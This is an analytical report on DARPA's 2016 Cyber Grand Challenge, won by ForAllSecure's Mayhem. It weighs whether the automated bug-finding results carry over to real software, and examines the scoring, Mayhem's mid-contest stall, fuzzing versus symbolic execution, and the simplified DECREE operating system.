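# Do Mayhem's Cyber Grand Challenge results carry over to real-world software?

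## The contest, the winning system and the positions in the dispute

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest in which computers attacked and defended programs without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched it in 2013, and Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the final on 4 August 2016. Contractors had written small programs for the final, with deliberate flaws, and these ran on a simplified operating system that existed only for the contest. Security researchers have therefore disagreed about what, if anything, the win implies for browsers, servers and other software that people use.

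### The contest

Computer security experts have long tested themselves at capture the flag, a game in which each team protects secret data, the "flags", on a server running the same unfamiliar programs as every other team's. Teams look for flaws in the programs, repair their own copies and exploit the same flaws in their opponents' copies. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) sets out much the same game, but replaces the people with cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and patch software flaws by themselves.

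Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that more than 100 American entrants registered to compete for a first prize of $2 million, and that DARPA cut the field to seven after a year. David Brumley ran ForAllSecure and taught at Carnegie Mellon University, so this is the winner's account. The finalists ranged from Raytheon, a large defence contractor, to two researchers at the University of Idaho. The fullest account by a rival is *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017). Shellphish, a group of academic hackers with roots at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third with its system, Mechanical Phish.

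DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that the final took almost ten hours, in front of some 5,000 people at a Las Vegas conference centre. An air gap cut the machines off from outside help. There were 96 scoring rounds (95 by Team Shellphish's count), each lasting at least five minutes. The organisers introduced 82 challenge sets, never more than thirty at once, and kept each in play for at least ten rounds. Each challenge set was a purpose-built vulnerable service, comparable to a small email server, and consisted of one or more binaries. A binary is a program in machine code, and the contestants did not get the human-readable source code.

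Each system sent its attacks, its patched binaries and any rules for filtering network traffic to an automated referee instead of interacting with its rivals directly. Attacks went live in the next round. DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the programme for spectators, explains that the referee mixed them in with thousands of legitimate requests, which also tested whether a patched service still worked. Patching a service took it offline for a round, and every rival could download the new version and look for holes in it. For each service, the referee multiplied scores for availability, security and successful attack, so a team that protected a service by breaking it earned no points for it.

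### DECREE and its seven system calls

The operating system was DECREE, short for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment. Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that organised the human capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in those years, describes it as a version of 32-bit Linux with a much smaller set of system calls. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to read input or get memory. DECREE has seven, and Team Shellphish matches six of them with familiar Linux calls:

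| System call | What it does | Linux counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| terminate | ends the program | exit |
| transmit | sends data out | send |
| receive | takes data in | recv |
| fdwait | waits until a communication channel is ready | select |
| allocate | gets memory | mmap |
| deallocate | gives memory back | munmap |
| random | supplies random data | – |

According to the reference manual, Legitimate Business Syndicate's *CGCABI*, the designers wanted as few entry points as possible while still letting authors write programs that "reflect real world services" and plant memory flaws in them. Among other things, the programs had to do without files. The designers also wanted repeatable runs. Given the same starting conditions and input, a DECREE program executes the same instructions and touches the same memory every time. This is very convenient for an automated analyst, because any crash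 can be reproduced on demand.

### What counted as a proof

In the qualifying event, making a program crash was enough. The final required a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows a flaw can be exploited. The rules allowed two types of proof.

A Type 1 proof shows that the attacker can control the program. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* explains that the attacker first agrees on two numbers with the contest's software. The attack must then make the target crash with one number in the instruction pointer (the processor register that holds the address of the next instruction) and the other in a second register. Team Shellphish adds that at least 20 bits of each had to match. Forty random bits would match about once in a trillion tries, so a success is good evidence that the attacker controlled the registers.

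A Type 2 proof shows that a program leaks data from its memory. DECREE placed a page of random data at a fixed address in every program's memory, and the attacker had to extract four consecutive bytes of it. These bytes stood in for a password or an encryption key.

Mayhem scored with a Type 2 proof against the University of Idaho team in round 5, and Lunge Technology's archive of contest data contains a trace of the attack. Programs keep return addresses in memory so that they can resume at the right place when a subroutine ends. Mayhem's input replaced one of these addresses, so the program jumped to bytes that Mayhem had just sent and ran them as instructions, which read from the secret page. DECREE allowed programs to run input as instructions by default, while current operating systems usually block this.

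### Mayhem and its makers

Mayhem was four years old by then. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a research tool from Carnegie Mellon that searched binaries for exploitable bugs and produced a working exploit for each one it reported. Avgerinos told Mastilak (*The Story of Mayhem*, 2021) that its makers had wanted a name for a system that "breaks" programs.

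Thanassis Avgerinos founded ForAllSecure in 2012 with Brumley and Alexandre Rebert. Bugcrowd, another security company, bought ForAllSecure in 2025. Avgerinos received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2014 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Athens. He is the first author of *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018), which describes the contest entry.

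### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Mayhem combined two ways of looking for flaws, since one alone is often not enough. For example, suppose a service reads four bytes, treats them as a whole number x, and crashes only if x + 5 equals 1,000,000,007.

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, and exactly one of them crashes the toy program. At a thousand runs a second, a fuzzer would need about fifty days to try them all. Good fuzzers usually do much better than blind search because they keep any input that reaches new code and continue altering it. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer that every finalist used according to Team Shellphish, works this way. But this method doesn't help with the toy program, because every wrong guess sends the program down the same path, however close it is to the right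 value, so the fuzzer gets no sign of progress.

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. If the program checks whether x + 5 equals 1,000,000,007, the analysis records that equation and a solver returns 1,000,000,002, with no further search. TechSpot's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch* quotes Brumley's own example, "x + 5 = 7". Longer programs are harder to analyze because every yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths. Thirty independent branches make more than a billion paths, and following even one symbolically is far slower than running the program.

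### One binary, step by step

In a slightly more realistic version of the toy service, the right four-byte number makes the service copy the user's message into a 64-byte space without checking the message's length, instead of crashing at once. The example below follows this imaginary binary through the stages that Brumley describes.

As soon as it receives the binary, Mayhem generates regression tests, which are inputs later used to check that a repaired version still behaves like the original. It also translates the machine code into a simpler notation that its tools can analyze.

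The fuzzer then sends inputs to the service and gets stuck at the four-byte check. The symbolic executor works out the number that passes the check and gives the fuzzer an input containing it. The fuzzer alters that input until it eventually produces a message well over 64 bytes, and the service crashes. At the end of the contest, ForAllSecure attributed 67% of the bugs to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution, but Brumley warns that this counts only the last step. Often the fuzzer found the bug after the symbolic executor had brought it to the right part of the code.

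Information also passed in the other direction, in what Brumley calls a feedback loop. Such a loop is easier to examine in Mechanical Phish, because Team Shellphish published its code. Its symbolic component retraced only the inputs that the fuzzer had marked as interesting, looked along each trace for branches that no input had yet taken, and solved for an input that would take one. It then passed the new input back to the fuzzer. Because the fuzzer had already discarded most of the paths, the doubling of paths at every branch was less of a problem.

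A crash is not yet a proof of vulnerability. Mayhem explored around each crash, on the theory that another bug was probably nearby, and a separate part of the system tried to turn the results into exploits. Ned Williamson, who worked on the exploit part, describes this division of labour in ForAllSecure's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* and adds that "Mayhem" can mean either the symbolic executor or the whole machine. For the toy service, building an exploit means calculating which bytes of the overlong message land on the return address. Placing one agreed number there and getting the other into a register turns the crash into a Type 1 proof. If those bytes instead hold the address of injected instructions, the crash can become a Type 2 proof, as in round 5.

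Meanwhile, Mayhem prepares its defence. It can apply general hardening, which makes a binary more difficult to exploit whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. Brumley compares this to seatbelts. One such change places a marker value beside the return address, so that an overflow can be detected when it overwrites the marker. Another restricts where the program may jump. Once Mayhem has found a particular crash, it can also rewrite the code at that spot. In the toy service, this would mean adding a length check before the copying starts.

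Mayhem generated a set of candidate patches, replayed the regression tests against them, and measured how each affected speed and memory use. A decision process then chose which patch to deploy, if any. Brumley writes that if a patch slowed the program by more than about 5%, it could be wiser to leave the buggy original in place, unless somebody seemed to be attacking it. Nobody knew in advance whether DARPA would send ten programs or a thousand, so the same process also allocated computing power and gave more of it to binaries that kept yielding bugs. This cycle repeated round after round without human input.

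### The positions

The sceptical position is that the result shows little about real software. Dave Aitel, a security researcher who hosted the mailing list Dailydave, comes closest to it, though he mostly asks questions. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, a message from April 2017, Aitel (2017) wondered whether the final score was "essentially noise for the thing we actually care about", and whether Mayhem could find any kind of bug that freely available tools could not. In *CGC vs Common Sense*, sent the same day, Aitel (2017) passed on the harsher opinion of an unnamed hacker, who thought the contest had diverted some of the best program-analysis teams in the world from more useful work. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* is milder and treats the event as a technology demonstration that need not be a model for securing real networks.

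People at ForAllSecure say the methods carry over. In *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, Williamson argues that fuzzing and symbolic execution together find bugs in everyday programs that other tools have missed. Brumley goes further, saying in a WIRED article reproduced in Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* that the contest "showed that fully autonomous security is possible". Both men were speaking for a company that sold Mayhem. Avgerinos has left few first-person statements on the question, and Williamson's and Brumley's views may not be his.

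Team Shellphish regards the contest as only a first step, though an important one. The team calls its own Mechanical Phish a "glorified research prototype" that would need a lot of engineering before real-world use. Mike Walker, who ran the programme at DARPA, was more jubilant on the night. In DARPA's announcement he claimed a proof of principle, but he likened the final to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he conceded had not gone very far.

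## What the contest scores measured

Mayhem's final score is a poor measure of how well it found flaws, because a team's points also depended on how fast its patched programs ran and how well it guessed what the other six machines would do.

### How a team earned points

In every round, each team received a score for each challenge set in play. The formula in DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* multiplies three terms, and the final scaled the product by 100:

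score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and, according to Team Shellphish, was the lower of two scores, one for whether the service still worked and one for its performance. A patch could add up to 5% to running time and 5% to memory use without penalty, but DARPA did not say before the final how it would penalise larger increases. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation was 1 + k/6, where k is how many of the six rivals the team's exploit worked against.

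Perfect play therefore earned 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points, the maximum given in Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*. An idle machine, which left the original binary running and never attacked, earned 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points if nobody proved a flaw in the service and 100 if somebody did.

A service scored nothing during the round it was offline for patching. A team with no exploit of its own lost 200 points by patching a service that nobody was attacking. If rivals were attacking it, the team lost 100 points in the offline round and saved 100 in each later round of attack. Alexandre Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, says in ForAllSecure's podcast that the best strategy would have been to see one round into the future. Mayhem had to guess, and it treated finding a bug within seconds as a sign that rivals would find it too. Its makers also had it send inputs that crashed a service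 without exploiting it, hoping rival machines would waste a round on a patch.

### A machine that did nothing

*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) uses raw data released by DARPA to calculate what an idle machine would have scored. Its author is a security researcher whose employer had also worked on the contest. Fuzyll's script gave the machine 200 points per challenge set per round, or 100 if any team had successfully used a proof of vulnerability against that challenge set. The idle machine would have scored 258,500, finishing third behind Mayhem (270,042) and Xandra (262,036) and winning $750,000.

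A perfect machine would have scored 568,800, but no finalist could realistically have approached that, since it assumes that all six rivals stay open to every attack. The same totals show why teams could score so well by doing nothing. They imply 1,422 scores per team, one for each challenge set in each round, and a proof succeeded in only 259 of those cases (18%).

fuzyll gives two caveats. The analysis trusts the organisers to have scored each round correctly. It may also miss attacks that failed because every rival had already patched, but that would have worked on a machine that never patched. Team Shellphish ran a separate estimate that deals with part of the second problem. It treated a challenge set as exploited in every round after the first successful attack on it, and the idle machine still came third, with 255,678 points.

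Mayhem beat the idle machine by 11,542 points. Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round figures shows where that margin came from:

| Rounds | Mayhem | Idle machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 17,508 | 17,600 | −92 |
| 7–29 | 69,693 | 57,900 | +11,793 |
| 30–95 | 182,841 | 183,000 | −159 |
| All | 270,042 | 258,500 | +11,542 |

Mayhem built its whole lead in 23 rounds, during which it scored about 20% more than it would have by idling. Over the remaining two thirds of the contest, it scored very slightly less than it would have by idling, and from round 71 to round 94 the two scores were identical.

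### The stall

They are identical because Mayhem had stopped playing. Tyler Nighswander, a member of its team, says in *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017) that the system "started degrading" at about round 30. Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, by Team Shellphish's count.

In the team's account on ForAllSecure's podcast, they noticed that Mayhem had sent no network traffic for a round. This should have been impossible, since it was built to send fake attacks even when it had no real ones. The same thing happened in the next rounds, and the team asked for a reboot. DARPA checked its own equipment, found no fault there and refused, because the contest was supposed to be fully autonomous and, as DARPA's Mike Walker says, "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

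Nobody knows for certain why Mayhem stalled. It was trying to submit work for rounds that had already ended, so it had probably fallen behind on incoming data, and a failing disk in its main database machine may have slowed it down. Ned Williamson says the team had never run it for so long, and Team Shellphish says DARPA's practice sessions generally lasted about half an hour. A company using Mayhem on its own software would have restarted it, so the stall is weak evidence about its ability to find bugs.

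Mayhem's failure during the contest complicates the idle-machine result. In rounds 7 to 29, teams proved vulnerabilities in an average of almost five of the fifteen or so challenge sets per round. After that, the average was about two. Rebert gives this as a big reason why Mayhem kept its lead, because without its own exploits there were few attacks and "being down" became a good strategy. He calls it an artifact of the scoring. If Mayhem had kept working, idling would probably have looked worse.

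fuzyll still defends the design. In the qualifying event, teams lost points for leaving known flaws unpatched, whereas in the final only a rival's attack could cost them anything. General hardening already existed, and the organisers wanted machines that understood a particular flaw well enough both to prove it and to repair it. On this view, a good score for an idle machine shows how hard the problem was and how incomplete the entrants were. That seems fair to the organisers, but it leaves the sceptics' point standing, because points that a team can collect without any analysis are no measure of analysis.

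### Did the finalists really differ?

In April 2017 Aitel asked the contest's participants whether there was any real difference between the competitors, whether symbolic execution made a fuzzer 10% better or 1%, and which bugs nobody could find and why. He also quoted the unnamed hacker's jibe about AFL, a fuzzer written by lcamtuf: "All we learned is that lcamtuf is good at computers."

The finalists did differ, but not in the order of their scores. Team Shellphish counted successful attacks:

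| Machine | Final score | Flags captured | Challenge sets it exploited | Challenge sets on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

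Mechanical Phish exploited nearly four times as many challenge sets as Xandra but finished behind it. Over the first 49 rounds, Mayhem exploited ten challenge sets and Mechanical Phish six, although Mechanical Phish captured more flags even in those rounds. So Mayhem was a very strong attacker while it ran, and its makers' claim to have had the best machine is plausible but unproven.

Mechanical Phish lost because of its policy of patching everything. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points from the offline rounds alone. By the team's estimate, the same machine with the same exploits would have scored 271,506 if it had patched a service only after attacking it, and would have won the contest by under 1,500 points. The team warns that this is "all fantasy", since every other entrant, Mayhem above all, could also have done better if things had gone differently.

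The measurements were also noisy. Before anyone could patch, all teams ran identical binaries and should have had identical availability, but their averages ranged from 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for Jima. If the luckiest and unluckiest teams had traded luck, a total score would have shifted by 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place. Changes to one service also affected the measured performance of others. When Mechanical Phish patched a single binary in round 39, the measured performance of all its earlier patches fell sharply, and it withdrew them. Its score dropped from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next, according to fuzyll's data. Team Shellphish concludes that this kind of luck could have changed the order of all the teams except the winner.

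Aitel (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, complained that performance counted so heavily that the scores hid the information he wanted, and found it telling that Mayhem had won while "basically off for half the contest". Brumley argues that a contest about real security has to measure function and speed, because owners won't install a patch that breaks their system. According to IEEE Computer Society's *House Rules* (2018), the designers built real-world constraints into the scoring so that the resulting systems would be fit for use elsewhere. This is a good reason to measure performance, but the total then combines a machine's ability to find flaws with whether an owner would accept its repairs. Aitel was asking only about the ability to find flaws.

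Aitel also complained that the machines could see one another's attacks, so that "you no longer [know] what they FOUND and what they SAW". Jordan Wiens, who had helped to make a video analysis of the final, confirmed in reply that replaying a rival's exploit "was absolutely a thing". Each machine received nearly all the traffic sent to its own server and could test it for working attacks. Rubeus took advantage of such testing by replacing some of its services with versions containing a fake flaw that could be reached only on hardware other than the contest's. This fooled rivals that tested their attacks on their own hardware.

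The counts of exploited challenge sets in the table may therefore include some copying. The same visibility led to the most impressive episode Wiens describes. One machine attacked a service by running injected code. The defending machine patched the service to stop injected code from running, and the attacker switched to an exploit built from instructions already in the program. The defending machine then filtered out the network traffic that identified the new attack. Wiens says all this took less time than very good humans would need to exploit the original bug, but he admits that nobody knows why the machines behaved as they did.

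### Which flaws they proved

Chris Eagle summarized the attacks in a post to Aitel's mailing list. He had the raw data but stressed that he did not speak for DARPA. The machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 challenge sets. Most were stack overflows, the same kind of error as in the toy service. Eagle thought only one successful proof was a legitimate case of heap corruption, which is damage to the memory a program allocates as it runs. He pointed out that every challenge used its own heap code, which the competitors had never seen.

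These results are narrow and support the sceptics, but in at least five of the 20 challenge sets the machines found flaws that the challenge writers had not intended. Those were ordinary programming mistakes, which is what a tool for real software has to find.

Machines may have found flaws in some of the other 62 challenges without proving them. Team Shellphish reports that Mechanical Phish identified exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a stray line of code had disabled its exploits for challenge sets made of several binaries. Nighswander, joking about his own bias, blames the low count on Mayhem's breakdown and adds that the challenges were not beginners' exercises. The published source code marks the intended flaws, so listing the ones nobody proved would be easy enough. Explaining why each machine missed them, which is what Aitel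 most needed, would be much harder.

### What symbolic execution added

Brumley attributes 67% of Mayhem's bugs to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution. This split does not answer the question about symbolic execution, because it credits each bug only to the technique that took the last step. The bug in the toy service would be credited to fuzzing alone. The split could also give symbolic execution too much credit, since a fuzzer might have found some of the 33% an hour later without help.

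Another entrant's system also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system, entered for the qualifying event, that logged the history of every crash. Most crashes began with recorded network traffic, which went to the fuzzer, then to a symbolic executor, then back to the fuzzer, which produced the crash. Crediting each crash only to the tool that produced it would give fuzzing nearly all the credit.

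*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) cites a 24-hour comparison in which the fuzzer AFL found 68 bugs and the symbolic executor angr found 16 in the same programs. The finalists used symbolic execution to help a fuzzer, not to replace one, so running each method alone doesn't settle the question either.

The right test is to run a fuzzer with and without the symbolic executor on the same amount of hardware. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Shellphish did this on 232 CGC programs, and Aitel (2018), in *To DARPA, re CGC!*, reproduced the results:

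| Processor cores for AFL | Cores for AFL's symbolic helper | Programs crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 106 |
| 4 | 2 | 111 |
| 4 | 12 | 118 |

Moving two of the six cores to symbolic execution produced five more crashes, or about 5%, which is between Aitel's 10% and 1%. Fuzzing is random, so some of this small difference may be luck. The figure of 118 has no proper comparison because Shoshitaishvili ran out of budget before trying AFL on 16 cores. Both setups also gave the fuzzer a dictionary, a list of special values to try, which can get it past some of the checks that symbolic execution is good at passing. Aitel was not convinced and challenged his readers to repeat the experiment with newer fuzzers to show that the equation-solving was "not just a huge waste of time".

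These were crashes in contest programs, and no equivalent figures for Mayhem are public. Symbolic execution seems to have helped, though probably by less than the 33% figure suggests.

### Mayhem against people

After its win, Mayhem entered the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON and came last of 15 teams. The final table in Brumley's article lists 72,047 points for Mayhem, 73,368 for the team above it, and 113,555 for the winner, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). Brumley was PPP's faculty mentor, and some PPP players had worked on Mayhem.

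The organisers had adopted the CGC format so that the machine could take part. The match therefore compares Mayhem with skilled people on programs written for DECREE, and provides no evidence about whether its methods carry over to ordinary software. Brumley calls Mayhem competitive and notes that it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. However, the narrow gap to the next team is weak evidence of competitiveness if the organisers also kept a scoring formula that gave teams points for doing nothing.

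The comparison was also flawed. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast, Vamosi interviewed people from both sides. Nighswander recalls about a dozen programs at most, all very hard, whereas the CGC final had many more of mixed difficulty. The organisers had also rebuilt the contest's software from scratch, and their traffic records swapped sender and receiver. The human players noticed the mistake and reversed the labels. Mayhem could not interpret the data until Rebert spent a night fixing the problem, which the looser rules allowed. It then found a few more crashes.

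Mayhem did beat the experts at least once. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, which was enough to crash the program but looked very awkward to exploit. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was still working on it for PPP when Mayhem attacked the team through the same bug. Mayhem's exploit zeroed the last byte of a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong variables, and then used that error to attack a second time.

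## What DECREE left out and how much it matters

All of these results, including the match against people, come from programs written for DECREE. Unlike ordinary Linux programs, DECREE programs could not open files or network connections, run several threads at once, respond to signals, share memory with other programs or load standard libraries. Each of these features would have made the machines' work harder, some much more than others.

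### The missing features

Files would complicate the toy service from the first section. In DECREE, its behaviour depends only on the bytes that a client sends. A Linux version might instead read the maximum message length from a configuration file. The file would then also determine whether a long message crashes the service, and a fuzzer that alters only the message would never find the crash if the file set a safe limit. A symbolic executor can treat the file's contents as unknown, but then every check on them adds a branch, and so does the possibility that the file is missing. Ten file operations that can each succeed or fail allow 1,024 combinations of outcomes.

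DECREE programs could not open a socket, which is a program's end of a network connection. They exchanged messages with clients throughout the contest but did not set up the connections themselves. *cgc cbs*, a later collection of the contest's programs and tools, still includes the separate launcher that feeds them input in tests. A program only had to read from and write to numbered channels, as shown by the call definitions that kevinkoo001 reproduces in *Cyber Grand Challenge by DARPA*. Programs in the same challenge set could also send each other messages. A Linux server has to open a socket, wait for clients and keep track of each one, and a flaw may appear only after a particular sequence of connections. Many fuzzers deliver their input as a single file, so somebody first has to redirect that input to the server.

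DECREE did not have threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and use the same memory. Mayhem therefore did not have to deal with the problems they cause in the contest. If two threads take ten steps each, their steps can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a flaw may appear in only a few of them. The order can also change between runs on the same input. A fuzzer that keeps any input reaching new code then can't tell whether the input or the timing made the difference, and a crash may disappear when someone tries to reproduce it.

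Signals cause similar trouble. A signal is a notice from the operating system, for example that a timer has run out, and it can interrupt a program to run a special routine. It can arrive between almost any two instructions. If one arrives while the toy service is halfway through updating a message and its recorded length, the routine may find that the two don't match. A tool looking for such flaws has to consider an interruption at a great many points on every path.

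With shared memory, a second program can change data while the first is using it. A service might check that a length is at most 64, and the other program might raise it to 500 just before the service starts copying. Symbolic executors normally treat a value in memory as fixed until the program under analysis changes it. With shared memory, they would have to treat the result of every read as a new unknown.

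Unlike DECREE's other omissions, the lack of standard libraries made some things harder. Most Linux programs load shared code for common jobs such as copying text, and a tool has to find and analyze that code or replace it with a summary of what it does. DECREE programs contained all their own code. However, a tool's makers can summarize a Linux library routine once and reuse the summary for thousands of programs. They couldn't do this for heap code in the CGC final because, as Eagle pointed out, it was new in every challenge.

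Leaving out files and threads also ruled out whole kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker trick a service into sending a private file or let two threads overwrite each other's data. The contest therefore provides no evidence about how well Mayhem would find such flaws.

### Tedious work or an unsolved problem?

A symbolic executor works with equations instead of actual values, so it needs a model of what each system call does to the program. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE has seven. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a later article on the Shellphish system, calls writing these models "tedious". It treats the task as an engineering problem, which needs a lot of work by skilled developers, rather than a problem that needs new science, such as deciding which paths to explore first.

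On this view, DARPA mostly spared teams tedious work that they could do with enough time. That seems right for files and most other system calls. It's less convincing for threads and signals, because even a perfect model of them leaves the tool with an enormous number of extra paths to choose among, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues class that choice as a scientific problem.

A fuzzer doesn't need most of these models, since it can run the program on the real operating system. DECREE therefore probably helped symbolic execution more than fuzzing, but fuzzers benefited too. The fuzzer in Cyberdyne, Trail of Bits' system, imitated DECREE inside a single process and kept all input and output in memory. It also saved a snapshot of each program just before the program read its first input, so later runs could skip the setup. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*,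 report that one such process typically completed a million runs an hour. Imitating Linux in the same way would take far more work.

### Small programs

Most binaries in the qualifying event were also relatively small compared with word processors or browsers, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. Nearly all were compiled without optimizations, which leaves machine code closer to what the programmer wrote, and only a few contained code meant to disguise how they worked.

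A program's size affects how hard it is to find flaws, because more code usually means more branches, but it may affect repair even more. When a patching tool inserts instructions into a binary, the code after them moves, and every stored address that refers to that code has to change. The tool must decide which numbers are addresses. In a 32-bit program, 134,512,640 could be the location of a routine or a quantity. If the tool mistakes a quantity for an address, it changes the number and may break the program.

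Mechanical Phish's patching tool, Ramblr, made these decisions using rules of thumb that could not guarantee a correct answer. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used it successfully on other programs after the contest, though none that they considered huge. Although their patches had done well, they expect unsatisfactory results on large or complex binaries, for which they say Ramblr "does not seem to be an ideal choice". ForAllSecure similarly says in a blog post about Mayhem that patching without human help had "yet to be done in the real world".

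DECREE made patching harder in one respect. Some repair methods supervise a program while it runs, using facilities for starting and debugging processes. DECREE lacked these, so every team had to change the binary itself.

### What the defenders reply

People who built the machines generally agree that DECREE was simple, and say this was deliberate. Williamson, of the Mayhem team, says in ForAllSecure's podcast that DARPA wanted to compare search algorithms, not how well teams had adapted to the "random idiosyncrasies" of Linux. His teammate Nighswander adds that a completely new system put the entrants on an equal footing, because nobody could use a ready-made tool. Goodman and Dinaburg give much the same reason. This is a good reason, because a contest on Linux might have gone to whichever team had modelled the most system calls. But using DECREE also meant that the final did not test how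 much work it would take to adapt the winner to Linux.

Nighswander has also argued that plenty of complexity remained, because the contest's programs recreated Heartbleed, SQL Slammer and other famous flaws. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, let a client send a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. This is very close to what DARPA called a Type 2 proof. SQL Slammer was a worm that spread in 2003 by overflowing a buffer in Microsoft's database software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of released samples* describes a practice program that DARPA gave to entrants before the qualifying event. It reproduced MS08-067, a Windows flaw, and an input had to satisfy a complicated condition to reach the faulty code.

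These examples show that programs limited to seven system calls can still contain serious, historically important mistakes. A machine that finds one is catching the same kind of error that people once overlooked, but in a much smaller program, without the rest of OpenSSL or Windows. Heartbleed was hard to notice partly because people had so much other code to read, and a recreation leaves that code out.

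Goodman and Dinaburg go further and call the contest's programs "most certainly real" because they behave in complex ways and contain flaws their authors didn't know about. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* adds that the programs include games, image processors and content management systems. The unintended flaws are the strongest part of this argument, because nobody designed them to suit an automated analyst, and the machines proved at least five of them in the final. But real flaws don't make the programs' environment realistic, and Trail of Bits itself concedes that "the real world doesn't run on DECREE".

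Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the CGC with DARPA's first contest for self-driving vehicles, a 2004 desert race. They think the CGC prototypes would struggle with "truly real-world software" as much as the desert vehicles would have struggled in a city. No vehicle finished that race, but by 2007 some could drive through a mock town. So the comparison supports the sceptics in the short run and the defenders in the long run. However, the vehicles improved through a quick series of harder contests, whereas DARPA did not start its next contest for cyber reasoning systems, which used real open-source code, until 2023.

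Avgerinos has no public reply to the critics on record. His university page describes Mayhem as "fully autonomous" and says that he prefers "practice over theory", but it does not discuss the contest's limits. His nearest statement is in the 2012 article he co-wrote with Cha and others, which lists managing a program's execution paths without running out of memory as one of two major technical challenges in finding exploitable bugs in binaries. DECREE did not remove that problem, although the small programs made it milder.

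### Moving Linux programs into DECREE

Trail of Bits' blog reports that its bug-finding system, Cyberdyne, found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs in the qualifying event but finished ninth, two places short of the final. A later version found bugs for Deep Red, Raytheon's team. Afterwards, Trail of Bits wanted to use Cyberdyne on Linux software, which gave it a practical reason to find out how much DECREE mattered. Instead of adapting Cyberdyne to Linux, the company ported Linux programs to DECREE.

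Moving programs from DECREE to other operating systems is fairly easy. Trail of Bits had two interns convert the contest's programs to run on Windows, Mac and Linux, mainly by replacing each DECREE system call with its native equivalent. But Linux programs rely on hundreds of system calls that DECREE doesn't have, so moving them to DECREE is harder.

Goodman and Dinaburg wrote their own version of the C standard library, the basic routines that most Linux programs rely on, using only what DECREE offered. Many of its routines were stand-ins. The one for creating a thread, for instance, might report success without creating one, or report that the feature did not exist. A few routines needed more care. The clock had to show a plausible date and never run backwards, and the main input channel had to work properly, or no test data would reach the program.

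With this library in place, converting a program took four steps. An engineer obtained the source code of the program and its dependencies, compiled it into clang's intermediate representation, joined the pieces into a single module, and linked that module to the substitute library. The build tools could then discard unused routines and avoid instructions that the symbolic executor handled badly. The result was an ordinary DECREE binary, and most of Cyberdyne needed no changes to analyze it.

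This is good evidence for the defenders, because Cyberdyne's methods worked on code that other people had written for purposes other than a contest. But converting a program avoids the features DECREE lacks instead of dealing with them. Engineers often had to turn off a program's threading first, and they could not convert programs that need shared memory or a graphical display. Goodman and Dinaburg recommend extracting the parts most worth testing, such as image decoders and compression libraries. These are the parts of ordinary software that most resemble a CGC challenge, since they take in bytes and process them.

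The conversion also needs source code. CGC machines had to work without it, and doing so was one of their more impressive abilities. The software's owner can usually supply the source, but an outsider examining a commercial product often can't get it.

### The zlib audit

In August 2016, the month of the final, Cyberdyne audited zlib, a widely used compression library, for Mozilla's Secure Open Source Fund. Goodman and Dinaburg believe this was the first paid automated security audit, and say it cost thousands of dollars less than a human one. They paired Cyberdyne with an analyzer from the company TrustInSoft.

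Cyberdyne found no memory-safety flaws in the zlib functions it tested. The audit's only findings came from the TrustInSoft analyzer, which had not been built for the CGC and which found places where the code relied on behaviour that C leaves undefined. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected no new flaws, because people had already examined zlib closely. The result is little evidence of how well Cyberdyne finds bugs, since a much worse tool would also have found none.

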